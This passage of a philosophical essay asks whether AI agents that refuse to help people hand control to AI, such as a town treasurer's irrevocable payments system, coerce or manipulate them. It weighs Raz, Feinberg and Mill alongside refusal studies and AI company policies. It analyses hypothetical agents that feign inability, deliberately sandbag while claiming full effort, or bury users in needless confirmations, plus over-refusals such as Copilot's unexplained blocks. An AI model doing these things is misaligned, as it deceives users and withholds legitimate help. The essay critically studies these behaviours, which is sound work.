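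The models also differed a great deal, so users could often find another one that would help. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests concerning defective rules, while Grok-4 helped with 58.0%. Since every model received the same requests, a user who tried all of them would have got help with at least about 58%. But Grok-4 also helped with 33.5% of the requests to break sound rules. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a newsletter article about the study, reports that Claude and Gemini often reasoned about whether a request was valid, whereas Grok was poor at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones.

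The newsletter also predicts that people will stop asking for this kind of advice on public forums such as Reddit as they turn to AI. The forums would then decline, leaving people whom an AI refused with fewer places to ask. The study didn't measure whether this is happening, but options could plausibly disappear this way without anyone intending it.

These results don't show how models respond to control-surrendering requests. The study covered requests for advice about breaking rules in cases of obvious injustice, while the treasurer is asking an agent to build something whose merits people could reasonably debate. The results might even suggest that models would help her. If they defer too much to authority, they may also follow a town official's instructions. The newsletter mentions separate work by Andy Hall that found models inclined to act on authoritarian directives.

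### Is there another model to turn to?

If the main AI companies all refused, the treasurer could try an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so other people can run it on their own computers and modify it. A company can change the rules of a model it runs itself, but it can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it used an index combining many benchmarks to find the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. So if only the best closed model could do a job in January, an open one could probably do it by about May.

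The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI's estimate rises to six months if catching up means scoring strictly higher than the closed model. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. Closed companies don't always release their best models, either. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

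Even an eight-month lag would hardly matter to the treasurer, because a small town's payments system doesn't require the most capable AI. The lag would matter more to someone with an urgent problem that only the newest models could solve.

But Epoch AI measures what models can do, and an open model that could build her system might still refuse. Pattison and colleagues included three open-weight families in their study, and the models most and least likely to help both came from other families. People can retrain an open model to refuse less, but the treasurer would probably have to hire someone to do that, and she could just as well hire a programmer to build the payments system.

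Neither Pattison and colleagues nor Epoch AI measured how often models refuse to help people surrender control. A researcher could test this by asking many models to build the same payments system twice, once with a way to revoke the AI's power and once without, and counting how many decline only the irrevocable version. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a treasurer who gets one refusal is likely to get twenty. Even twenty refusals to build the irrevocable version would leave her with an adequate range of options, unless the same models also refused her things she needs to carry on with her life.

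## When does a refusal become manipulation?

The treasurer's agent tells her openly that it won't build an irrevocable payments system, so she knows to look elsewhere. An agent could also avoid the job without telling her. It might pretend not to know how to build such a system, build one badly on purpose, or demand so many confirmations that she gives up. None of these is a threat, so none is coercion on Raz's conditions. But his independence condition also rules out manipulation, and whether these tactics are manipulative depends on what manipulation is.

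### Changing her mind or changing her options

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A robber with a gun coerces his victim by making it dangerous to keep her money. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives an example of manipulation, in which a swindler poses as a police officer trying to catch a dishonest bank teller and asks his victim to withdraw her life savings. She could still leave the money in the bank, but he has given her a false reason to take it out.

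Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used a wider category, manipulation of options, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). It means changing which choices a person has, or how burdensome they are, to steer what she does. It is a kind of "environmental" manipulation, which works on a person's situation. They drew on two sociologists who had distinguished this from "psychic" manipulation, which works on her mind.

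Suppose an employer wants to keep his accountant and quietly persuades every other firm in town not to hire her. She thinks carefully about the jobs she can get and decides to stay. On the wider view he has manipulated her, but on Raz's definition he hasn't, because there is nothing wrong with how she decided. He hasn't coerced her either, because he never threatened her. Raz can still object that the employer deliberately narrowed her options. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023), Enoch treats narrowing someone's options as an offence against autonomy in its own right, alongside coercion, deception and perhaps some manipulation.

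A case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow shows why people might want the wider category. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The man tricked the officer, but he got the psychiatrist to admit him without changing any of her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is natural to describe him as manipulating them both. Noggle would rather call what happened to the psychiatrist "maneuvering", and compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse.

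On the wider view, the treasurer's agent may be manipulating her options by building only revocable systems, if the company means to steer her. On Raz's definition it isn't, and his definition seems more useful here. The agent has made the revocable system cheaper, but the irrevocable one still costs her as much as it did before she asked. The employer, by contrast, took jobs away from his accountant. If making one option more attractive is enough for manipulation, a baker manipulates his customers by putting yesterday's bread on sale. Someone could accept that the baker does this and say that such manipulation is harmless, but then calling the agent's offer manipulation would not be much of a criticism.

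### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Raz doesn't explain in that sentence what it takes to pervert a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families and finds a weakness in each.

Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example, a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, is imaginary. Everyday manipulation is rarely like this, since people who are made to feel guilty usually think a lot about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers deception but not nagging, which the target easily notices. The entry groups Raz's own sentence with a looser version, on which manipulation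 introduces non-rational influences into a decision. That version covers too much, because wearing a suit to an interview is also a non-rational influence.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation needn't bypass or subvert reason. He imagines James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James offered only arguments, and Jacques reasoned consistently from his own beliefs. If this is manipulation, as it seems to be, we can't always identify a manipulator by the quality of his arguments and may also need to know why he gives them.

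Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. Noggle holds that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to standards. For example, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter to their situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. He may do this by lying, by drawing attention to something irrelevant, or by leaving something out, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads. But a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may be manipulating her parents without tricking them.

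Pressure better explains the teenager's case. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it anyway, because refusing would be awkward. This is more than persuasion and less than coercion. But the swindler's victim is under no pressure when she goes to the bank, so not all manipulation is pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

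Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain what the two have in common. In later work, Noggle proposes that both cause mistakes. Trickery makes people believe or feel something they shouldn't, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will work, and that influences just resemble clear cases of manipulation more or less closely.

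### Five ways of not building the system

Fortunately, these accounts mostly agree about what the agent might do:

| What the agent does | Does it distort how she decides (Raz)? | Is it hidden influence? | Is it trickery? | Is it pressure? | Does it manipulate her options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly and gives its reasons | No | No | No | No | No |
| Refuses openly and offers a revocable system | No | No | No | No | Arguably, if the company wants to steer her |
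| Falsely says it can't build the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Builds it badly on purpose and claims full effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the aim is to use up her time or money |
| Adds delays and defaults to wear her down | Yes, if she gives up from exhaustion | Only if she doesn't notice | Only if it disguises them | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the agent explains that nobody could correct an irrevocable system if it started paying the wrong people. This is true and relevant, and the treasurer can decide how much weight to give it. Enoch thinks that merely giving people information they need doesn't infringe their autonomy, because the information becomes part of their reasoning.

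The way the agent gives its reasons could still be manipulative. Enoch imagines an employer who explains to his staff why they should save more for retirement, but in a deep voice because he knows people trust deep voices. He is partly persuading and partly steering them. An agent that described the danger in lurid detail to frighten the treasurer would be doing much the same.

The agent could also give good reasons for refusing that aren't the real ones. Perhaps the company rules out irrevocable systems because it charges a monthly fee for managing revocable ones, and it trained the agent to talk about safety because that sounds better. The safety argument is just as strong, but the treasurer now has a false belief about why the agent is making it, and she may trust the agent's next recommendation more than she should. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions they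 don't have, so he would count this as manipulation. Gorin's story about the cousins suggests that he would be right.

When the agent offers a revocable system instead, there is reason to call this manipulation only under the wider category. That would change if the agent oversold the revocable system, for instance by claiming that no corrupt official could ever tamper with it.

### Refusals in disguise

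If the agent falsely says that it can't build the system, the treasurer has the same options as after an open refusal, including hiring a programmer. But she may conclude that the idea is technically impossible and drop it, or pay for an expensive specialist when an ordinary programmer would do. Her decision then depends on the agent's false statement, which is manipulation on both Raz's definition and the trickery account.

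It matters whether the agent is lying. Noggle defines a lie as asserting something one doesn't believe in order to get someone else to believe it. An agent could instead be mistaken about what it can do. Philosophers who favour the trickery account disagree about such cases. Some judge them by whether the influencer regards the belief as faulty, and others by whether it is faulty.

Deliberately poor work is worse than a refusal. Suppose the agent delivers a system that fails on every large payment and says this is the best it can do. The treasurer has lost several weeks, and she has little reason to try another builder because she thinks she has already seen a competent attempt. If she doesn't notice the fault before the town starts using the system, people won't get paid.

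An agent can disguise a refusal without saying anything false. Gorin describes a doctor who has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment for one of her less serious illnesses. She insists on having it, and he doesn't want to hurt her feelings, so he tells her truthfully that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, instead of telling her that 90 percent do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. An agent could do the same by telling the treasurer only about automated payments systems that failed. She would drop her plan and think she had decided against it herself.

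The doctor's patient would have been better off with an honest refusal, however upsetting. She could have argued with him, complained to the hospital or asked for another doctor, but she didn't know he had refused her. The treasurer is in the same position when the agent lies about its abilities or the quality of its work. These cases go beyond non-assistance because they mislead the person as well as leaving her without help.

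A lie that protects the town might be defensible, since most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. But if manipulation is wrong to some degree even when it is justified, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work. The agent can nearly always stay out of the project honestly by saying no. A lie's only advantage is that it might stop the treasurer from going to someone else. To justify it, one would have to show that her system would do enough harm to make deceiving her acceptable, and that she would probably find another builder if she knew the truth.

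An AI might tell the man who wants to hand over his finances a kinder lie, for his own good, but the lie would still be wrong. People object to manipulation even when it benefits them, so harm to the target can't be the only thing wrong with it.

### Wearing her down

An agent can also agree to build the irrevocable system and then make the process as tedious as possible. It asks the treasurer to confirm her choice, asks again the next day, sends her a long questionnaire, and switches the project back to the revocable design whenever she opens it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for efforts to discourage people from doing something by making it needlessly hard.

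Enoch's argument about nudges helps explain what is wrong with this. A nudge uses knowledge of human psychology to arrange a choice so that people tend to choose a certain way, without coercing them. For example, an employer may enrol everyone in a pension plan unless they tick a box to leave. Ticking the box takes almost no effort, but many people never do it.

Enoch separates two parts of autonomy to show what a nudge takes away. Sovereignty is having the final say, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. He imagines a diner who keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting. A cafeteria owner who knows this puts the bacon away from eye level, and the diner doesn't take any. The diner could have taken it, so he kept his sovereignty, and he did what his deepest commitments required. Yet Enoch thinks something is missing, because where the owner put the bacon is part of why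 the diner kept kosher at lunch. He compares this to a good archer who hits the bullseye by luck. In his view, people are fully autonomous only if they live by their commitments because they had the final say.

If the agent makes the revocable design the default and lets the treasurer change it with one click, it is nudging her. The default may suit her, since she cares most about honest government. But if she ends up with that design mainly because it was the default, she has played less of a part in the decision. Enoch thinks this loss comes in degrees. It is larger when the default has a strong effect on people, and usually smaller when someone tells them about it.

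The delays go further than a nudge. In Enoch's examples, leaving a default takes almost no effort, but the treasurer may have to spend three weeks getting what she asked for. She still has the final say in theory, but the agent has made it hard to use. The man with the finances may be worse off still, because if he is deeply committed to a life without money worries, delays that keep him in charge of his money also stop him from living by that commitment.

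Whether the delays are manipulation on Raz's definition depends on how they affect the treasurer's decision. Suppose she calculates that her reform isn't worth three more weeks of questionnaires. The agent has made one option more burdensome, but her reasoning is sound, so only the wider category applies. Now suppose she still thinks the reform is worth the trouble, but gives up late one night because she can't face another form. Michael Cholbi has described how people whose resistance has worn down can form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Raz could fairly say that the agent has perverted how she reached her decision. The same questionnaire could have either effect, and the company might not know which.

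Some obstacles aren't manipulative. If the agent asks the treasurer once to confirm that nobody will ever be able to revoke the AI's power, and suggests that she sleep on it, it is giving her information and time to use it. If overloaded servers caused the delay instead, she would wait just as long, but nobody would be trying to change her mind. Enoch similarly thinks that a cafeteria owner who puts the bacon out of sight for no particular reason offends against the diner's autonomy less than one who does it to influence him, and perhaps not at all.

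### Whose intention?

People can manipulate others without a clear plan. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get what he wants and be reckless about how he gets it, and that he needn't be aware of this aim. Her account is relevant to AI because, if manipulation requires an intention, it may seem that an AI can't manipulate anyone.

Suppose a company rewards its agent during training whenever customers end up with a revocable system, and never checks how the agent achieves this. The agent might learn to exaggerate technical difficulties or drag out the work, although nobody at the company wanted that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses to such cases. Perhaps manipulation doesn't require intention, or perhaps the technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether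 the influence reveals reasons to them, so the agent's behaviour could be genuine manipulation. Or the fault may lie with designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

Blaming the designers' carelessness seems the most practical of these approaches. It is hard to establish whether an AI system intends anything, but a company can test whether its agent tells customers the truth about what the agent can do.

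### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. Thezvi quotes and endorses its rule on partial help in a blog post, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The rule is that if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means doing worse work on purpose while implying that this is the best it can do. If Claude declines, it should say so openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but it can keep its reasons to itself when that seems prudent.

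The rule directly forbids presenting poor work as full effort. A false claim of inability would break the constitution's general honesty standards, which include being non-deceptive and non-manipulative, according to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. One reason the constitution gives for these standards is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential.

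Letting Claude withhold its reasons is harder to assess. On Noggle's account, deliberately leaving out relevant information can be manipulation, and the agent's reasons might well help the treasurer improve her design. But if the agent tells her plainly that it is refusing and won't explain why, she knows she hasn't heard its reasons and can ask another expert what might be wrong with her plan. This is less helpful than a refusal with reasons, but it doesn't seem manipulative unless the agent keeps quiet to mislead her.

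OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in September 2025 changed how models should refuse, to make their responses more helpful and transparent when a request raises safety concerns. Under the same revision, agents should prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible actions, which would give an agent grounds for raising the treasurer's design with her openly. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which an agent would not be following if it could build her system but said it couldn't.

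Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes, and OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A customer may also use a model through another business's product. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to being transparent when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, but only encourages other developers to follow the same principles. If the treasurer's agent came from such a developer, she might be unable to look up what the developer had told the model to refuse, and would depend on the agent to tell her.

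## Does a principle about states apply to an AI company?

Raz wrote his harm principle for governments. An AI company has no police or prisons, and nobody elected it. Unlike an AI company, a government also claims a right to be obeyed, and Raz has a theory of when that claim is justified. But a rule that a company trains into a model can affect more people than most laws do, so someone might think the principle should bind the company too.

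### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz, who values autonomy highly, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authorities are legitimate when they serve the people they direct, a view he calls the service conception. Its main condition is the normal justification thesis, which holds that a directive binds someone if following it makes her more likely to act on the reasons she already has than following her own judgement would.

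Suppose a food inspector tells a baker to throw away cream after two days. The baker already has good reason not to make her customers ill, and the inspector knows far more than she does about how fast bacteria grow. If she will make fewer customers ill by following his rule than by judging the cream by its smell, he has authority over her on this question.

Raz thinks the directive should then replace the baker's own judgement, not just be another consideration for her to weigh. If she overrode the inspector whenever the cream smelled fine, she would be relying on her nose again. The inspector doesn't have to be right every time. In a 2009 interview, published as Raz, Deng and Zhu's *Legal Philosophy through the Perspectives of Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025), Raz explains that even a mistaken law can bind people morally, because its force comes from the legitimacy of the authorities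 behind it.

Better judgement isn't always enough to give someone authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) lists a second requirement of the service conception, the "Independence Condition", which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. An official who was good at predicting happy marriages would still have no authority to tell the baker whom to marry. This condition is different from independence as a condition of autonomy.

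*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In the treasurer's town, for instance, the thesis would favour a software company over the council if the company were better at setting the budget, even though no resident had voted for it. Raz could sensibly reply that governing themselves matters more to the residents than having the best possible budget, but then good judgement alone could never give an AI company authority over the town.

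### The agent gives no orders

An AI that refuses a request doesn't usually claim authority of this kind because, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, it issues no commands. The treasurer's agent declines to build an irrevocable payments system but doesn't forbid her to have one, so she could hire a programmer without disobeying anyone.

The agent may also explain why the system is dangerous, which could give it theoretical authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, as a good weather forecaster does, from practical authorities, which give people reasons to act. The treasurer may have good reason to believe the agent about software, but that doesn't oblige her to obey it.

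AI companies issue directives in their terms of use. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) considers whether private technology companies get their authority from users' consent to such terms. It grants consent some role, but argues that opting out of the digital world is too great a burden to be a reasonable alternative. This is a strong objection to treating a click on "I agree" as full consent to whatever a company does. The objection is weaker when it concerns the terms of a single AI tool and users could switch to several others that meet the same need.

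An agent's refusal might be objectionable even if the agent claims no authority. A robber wrongs his victim, though he doesn't usually claim authority over him. Whether Raz's limit on coercion applies to a company then depends on whether its power over its users is enough like a state's.

### Rules for millions of users

The principle could reasonably be extended to AI companies. Raz's conditions for coercion don't mention states, and a company can subject someone's will to its own just as a government can. An AI company can also change a rule overnight for millions of people who had no say in it. Some of them will have organised their work around its product and will find it hard to stop using it.

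El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes AI refusals as a form of governance. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise an article and a report about the use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content" without specifying who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok provided summaries. El Touny asks what would happen to someone whose country or organisation allowed access only to Copilot. That person would have a serious complaint, whereas El Touny only had to open another chatbot.

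The case against extending the principle is stronger for plain refusals. If a company could refuse only to prevent harm, it would have to do every harmless thing its customers asked. Suppose a man wants an AI to write cruel jokes about his neighbour, to read alone and then delete. The company might reasonably not want to write them, even if nobody would suffer. A government would have to threaten the company with a penalty to make it write them, so a principle meant to limit coercion would require more of it.

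Kant's account of freedom helps explain what has gone wrong here. Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* (2004) defends it against a tradition, beginning with Mill, that asks when the state may interfere with an individual. Ripstein starts instead from how private people may legitimately be forced to treat one another. On this view, a person is free when nobody else decides what she uses her means for. Others can violate her freedom by taking away her means, making her pursue ends she doesn't share, or using her means for their own ends. They don't violate it just because she fails to get what she wanted.

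The agent's plain refusal does none of these things to the treasurer. If the agent cancelled her login to another tool, it would take away means she already had. If a law forced the company to build her system, the law would put the company's staff and computers to work for an end the company had rejected.

Raz wouldn't accept all of this, because he thinks people also need an adequate range of options. His ideal of autonomy is that people are part authors of their own lives. A company has no life of that kind, so the ideal protects its freedom only through the people who own it and work there. But those people have some claim not to take part in projects they object to, and a customer's disappointment does not normally override that claim.

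### Which of Raz's reasons carries over?

Raz objects that criminal penalties damage many options at once, but this hardly applies to a company that declines one request. The company's closest equivalent to a criminal penalty is closing someone's account, which could be devastating if they kept all their work and records there. But closing an account is a separate act from refusing a request and needs its own justification.

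His other reason, that coercion expresses domination and disrespect, does apply to companies, because people can dominate one another without a state. If the company stopped the town's payroll to make the treasurer abandon her reform, it would be subjecting her will to its own. It would also do so if it secretly cut off her access to other tools. Someone who accepts Raz's view of states has good reason to say that a company, too, should do such things only to prevent harm, if at all.

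A plain refusal is harder to see as domination. Raz thinks coercion insults people because a social convention has given it that meaning, and the convention about what an AI's refusal expresses is hardly settled yet. El Touny writes that Copilot's refusal "felt less like protection and more like censorship". If most users came to feel this way, refusals might acquire an insulting meaning. Even so, the insult would probably depend on how the company refused. The company tells the treasurer what it won't do if it says "We don't build systems that nobody can switch off", but it treats her as someone who isn't owed an explanation if it says "blocked content".

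So a harm principle for companies would cover their threats and their interference with what people already have. It would leave them free to decline work for reasons other than preventing harm, unless they had a duty to do it.

### Who decided that the agent would refuse?

The treasurer may see the same refusal no matter who decided on it. If the company that trained the model chose the rule itself, the arguments above apply to that company.

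A customer of the company may have added the rule instead. For example, a firm that sells accounting tools to towns might build its product on the model and instruct it never to create irrevocable payment systems. The firm is then responsible for the rule, and the treasurer should complain to the firm. In El Touny's classification, adapted from earlier research, this is a "chain of command" refusal, in which the model declines because of an instruction in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's request).

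That customer could be a government. Suppose the county supplies the agent to its towns and configures it to refuse. The county is a state body, but here it is deciding what officials may do with public equipment, much as it might limit what a clerk can buy on the county's credit card. It doesn't threaten a private citizen with a penalty.

The law may also require the refusal. A government might threaten the company with a large fine unless it stops its model from doing something. If the company trains the model to decline in order to avoid the fine, then by Raz's conditions the government has coerced the company. His principle then applies without having to be extended to private companies. The service conception also applies, because the law claims authority over the company, whereas the agent never claimed authority over the treasurer.

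These sources can be hard to separate in practice. El Touny argues that companies facing possible lawsuits may refuse controversial requests as a precaution, since refusing is cheaper than a legal dispute. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* similarly observes that companies that build tools to enforce laws often enforce too much to reduce their liability. The state doesn't exactly coerce a company into refusing what the law allows. But if lawmakers can predict that companies will overreact, they should count the lost options among the law's drawbacks.

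### The European ban on sexual deepfakes

Legal requirements can lead to refusals. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

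The ban doesn't cover every model that could conceivably produce such material. A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

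Those who deploy a system break the law only if they use it to produce the material. The regulation's introductory text lists "refusal training" as a possible safeguard, along with filters, data cleaning and usage restrictions. The law therefore requires effective prevention but doesn't strictly require a chatbot to refuse anything. Training the model to refuse is one way for a company to comply.

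The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities can remove unsafe AI products from the EU market, according to Euronews (2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the required regulators.

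Raz's principle easily justifies the ban on intimate images. The European Union cites the danger to victims' dignity and personal autonomy, and the possibility of lasting psychological harm. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fake sexual video of her may leave her job or stop appearing in public, which is the kind of damage to a person's prospects that Raz has in mind. The ban's exceptions also fit his view. They cover cartoonish pictures, nudes that show no identifiable person, and images whose subject has agreed to them. Some people find all of these immoral, but under Raz's principle the state couldn't forbid them for that reason alone.

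The ban on child sexual abuse material needs a further argument when the material is wholly synthetic, because there may be no real child in it. The regulation's argument is that such material risks normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. This argument is still based on harm, but it depends on a prediction about how people will behave.

The regulation also acknowledges that its prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and defends them as proportionate. Raz would want such a defence, because the state is overriding the company's choice about what to make, and the threat of a fine is no less coercive when it is directed at a business.

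### A law against handing over control

A law requiring AI systems to refuse requests that surrender control would coerce companies in the same way, so lawmakers would need the same kind of justification: they would have to show that granting the requests would harm someone. They couldn't appeal to a company's freedom to decline work, because the law would take that freedom away from any company willing to build the treasurer's system.

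They would find this harder than justifying the ban on intimate images, where each image has an identifiable victim who didn't consent. The residents of the treasurer's town haven't consented either, but their loss is less obvious, particularly if the AI spends their money well. The man who wants to hand over his own finances has consented, and he is the person most affected. A law against helping him would threaten a company with a fine to protect a customer from himself. Raz's principle sometimes allows such paternalism, but the state would still have to justify it, even though the company would pay the fine.

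Such a law would also be hard to draft. We can usually tell whether a picture shows a real person naked, but delegation turns into surrender gradually. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover might refuse any request that resembled surrender, including ordinary arrangements that a customer could cancel with some paperwork. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by following the image ban and penalising only companies that intended their systems to grant such requests or lacked reasonable safeguards, but they would still have to define the requests clearly.

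Lawmakers may be able to protect a town's residents without fining the company or the treasurer. *The Death of the Legal Author* points out that legal authority always depends on a legal rule that confers it. A legislature could declare that no council has the power to give up control of its spending permanently. The treasurer could still install her system, but the council would keep the legal right to take the power back, and could tell the bank to stop accepting the AI's payment orders. This wouldn't work if the AI held the money in a form that no bank could freeze, such as cryptocurrency to which it had the only key. Lawmakers would then have a better argument for making companies refuse to build the system.

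## Is giving up human control a harm?

If an AI's refusal to help were itself coercive, whoever was responsible for it would need the same justification as lawmakers who required it: that it prevents harm. Raz understands harm as diminished prospects, so we need to know whose prospects suffer when people give up control, and how badly. This is hardest to settle when the only person who loses control is the one who asked to give it up.

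### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill would normally let a man hand over his finances, since he risks nobody but himself. But Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, and thought the law should not enforce such a contract. He wrote that freedom can't require that someone "should be free not to be free", because we leave people alone out of respect for their liberty, and this person is giving up all future use of his.

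In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) considers several readings of this argument and finds problems with most of them. If Mill wanted people to have as much freedom as possible over their lifetimes, the state could also ban suicide and, as the philosopher Richard Arneson points out, cigarettes and fried food. The argument might not rule out slavery either, because a kind owner could leave a slave with more freedom in practice than he had before. If Mill meant freedom under the law, a person might still sensibly trade some of it for something he values more. And if Mill wanted people's preferences satisfied over the long run, the state could overrule any adult who was likely to regret a choice.

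Feinberg thinks Mill should have kept to his more usual view that each person is sovereign over himself. On that view, someone may choose a life in which he makes no further choices, and stopping him infringes the autonomy he has when he makes that choice.

Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, offers Mill a better argument. People give up some freedom whenever they sign a contract, and Mill did not object to that. Slavery is different because the loss is complete and permanent. Ten imagines a man who sells himself, comes to detest his condition after a few years, and refuses to obey. If the law enforces the contract, it helps the owner harm someone who no longer consents. Ten suggests treating this as harm to another person, which Mill's principle allows the state to prevent. He would still let the law enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal often and limited what the owner could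 demand.

Suppose the man who gave the AI control of his finances turns fifty and wants to open a restaurant, but the AI won't release his savings. By Ten's reasoning, the company that runs the AI is keeping his money from him against his will, and his consent at thirty-five doesn't make that harmless. The comparison with slavery is imperfect because he has permanently given up control of his money but still decides where to go and whom to see.

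In one respect the man is worse protected than the would-be slave. Feinberg points out that when a court declines to recognise a slavery contract, the would-be slave can still serve his master, but he can leave if he changes his mind. Refusing to enforce the contract is enough to protect him. But if an irrevocable AI holds the only key to the man's savings, it will go on managing them even if the courts declare the arrangement void. To protect the man, someone has to prevent the arrangement beforehand or build a way out of it.

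### What does irrevocability add?

Mill noticed that when people voluntarily stay in a situation, their staying is some evidence that it suits them. A man who could take back control of his finances each month, and doesn't, is probably content. Once he can't take it back, his staying is no longer evidence that he is content.

Some philosophers think an irrevocable choice can also harm someone else, the person one later becomes. Donald Regan argued this about a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet. After a bad accident she may care much more about her future safety. He thinks she is then a different person in the relevant respect, and that the law may protect this person from the earlier one. On this view, the man's plan would harm his fifty-year-old self.

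Ten and Feinberg both reject this argument. Ten points out that a fatal accident leaves no later self to harm. A helmet that turned a death into a serious injury would therefore increase the harm done to others, which can't be right. Feinberg observes that a reformed murderer can feel remorse only if he is the person who committed the murder. The man who regrets handing over his money likewise regrets something he himself did.

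Feinberg discusses Derek Parfit's story about a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent. If he is the same person throughout, we still have to decide which of his wishes counts. Feinberg thinks she must keep her promise, because her husband was guarding against exactly this change. When the earlier and later choices are equally voluntary, Feinberg favours the earlier one.

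That seems right for the Russian, but less so for the man with the finances. The Russian settled one question that he understood well and continued to decide everything else. The man would settle thousands of questions he can't yet foresee, such as whether to pay for a sick child's treatment abroad. His earlier choice was voluntary, but he made it without most of those questions in mind.

Feinberg and Raz would also classify the man's loss differently. For Feinberg, a setback someone has consented to doesn't wrong him, so it isn't a harm in the sense that matters to the law. Raz's definition has no exception for consent. The man's prospects would hardly change if the AI would pay for the restaurant as soon as he asked. But if it refused, he could lose a career, and Raz could call that a harm serious enough for the state to consider preventing.

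### The residents who never agreed

The treasurer can't appeal to sovereignty over herself, because the spending power she wants to give away isn't hers. Feinberg makes this point about a voluntary slave whose owner orders him to kill a third person. The slave has agreed to obey every order, but he had no authority to waive the victim's right to life, because nobody can "give up what was not his in the first place".

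This makes the treasurer's plan a wrong to the residents, but it doesn't yet make it a harm. Suppose the AI spends the town's money honestly and well. A resident has lost her one vote among eight thousand on spending, but she can pursue her own career and friendships just as before, so her prospects are not obviously worse.

Raz could answer that officials owe residents a government they can vote out, and that denying them what they are owed harms them, even if the roads are well maintained. But someone who thinks officials owe residents only good services would disagree.

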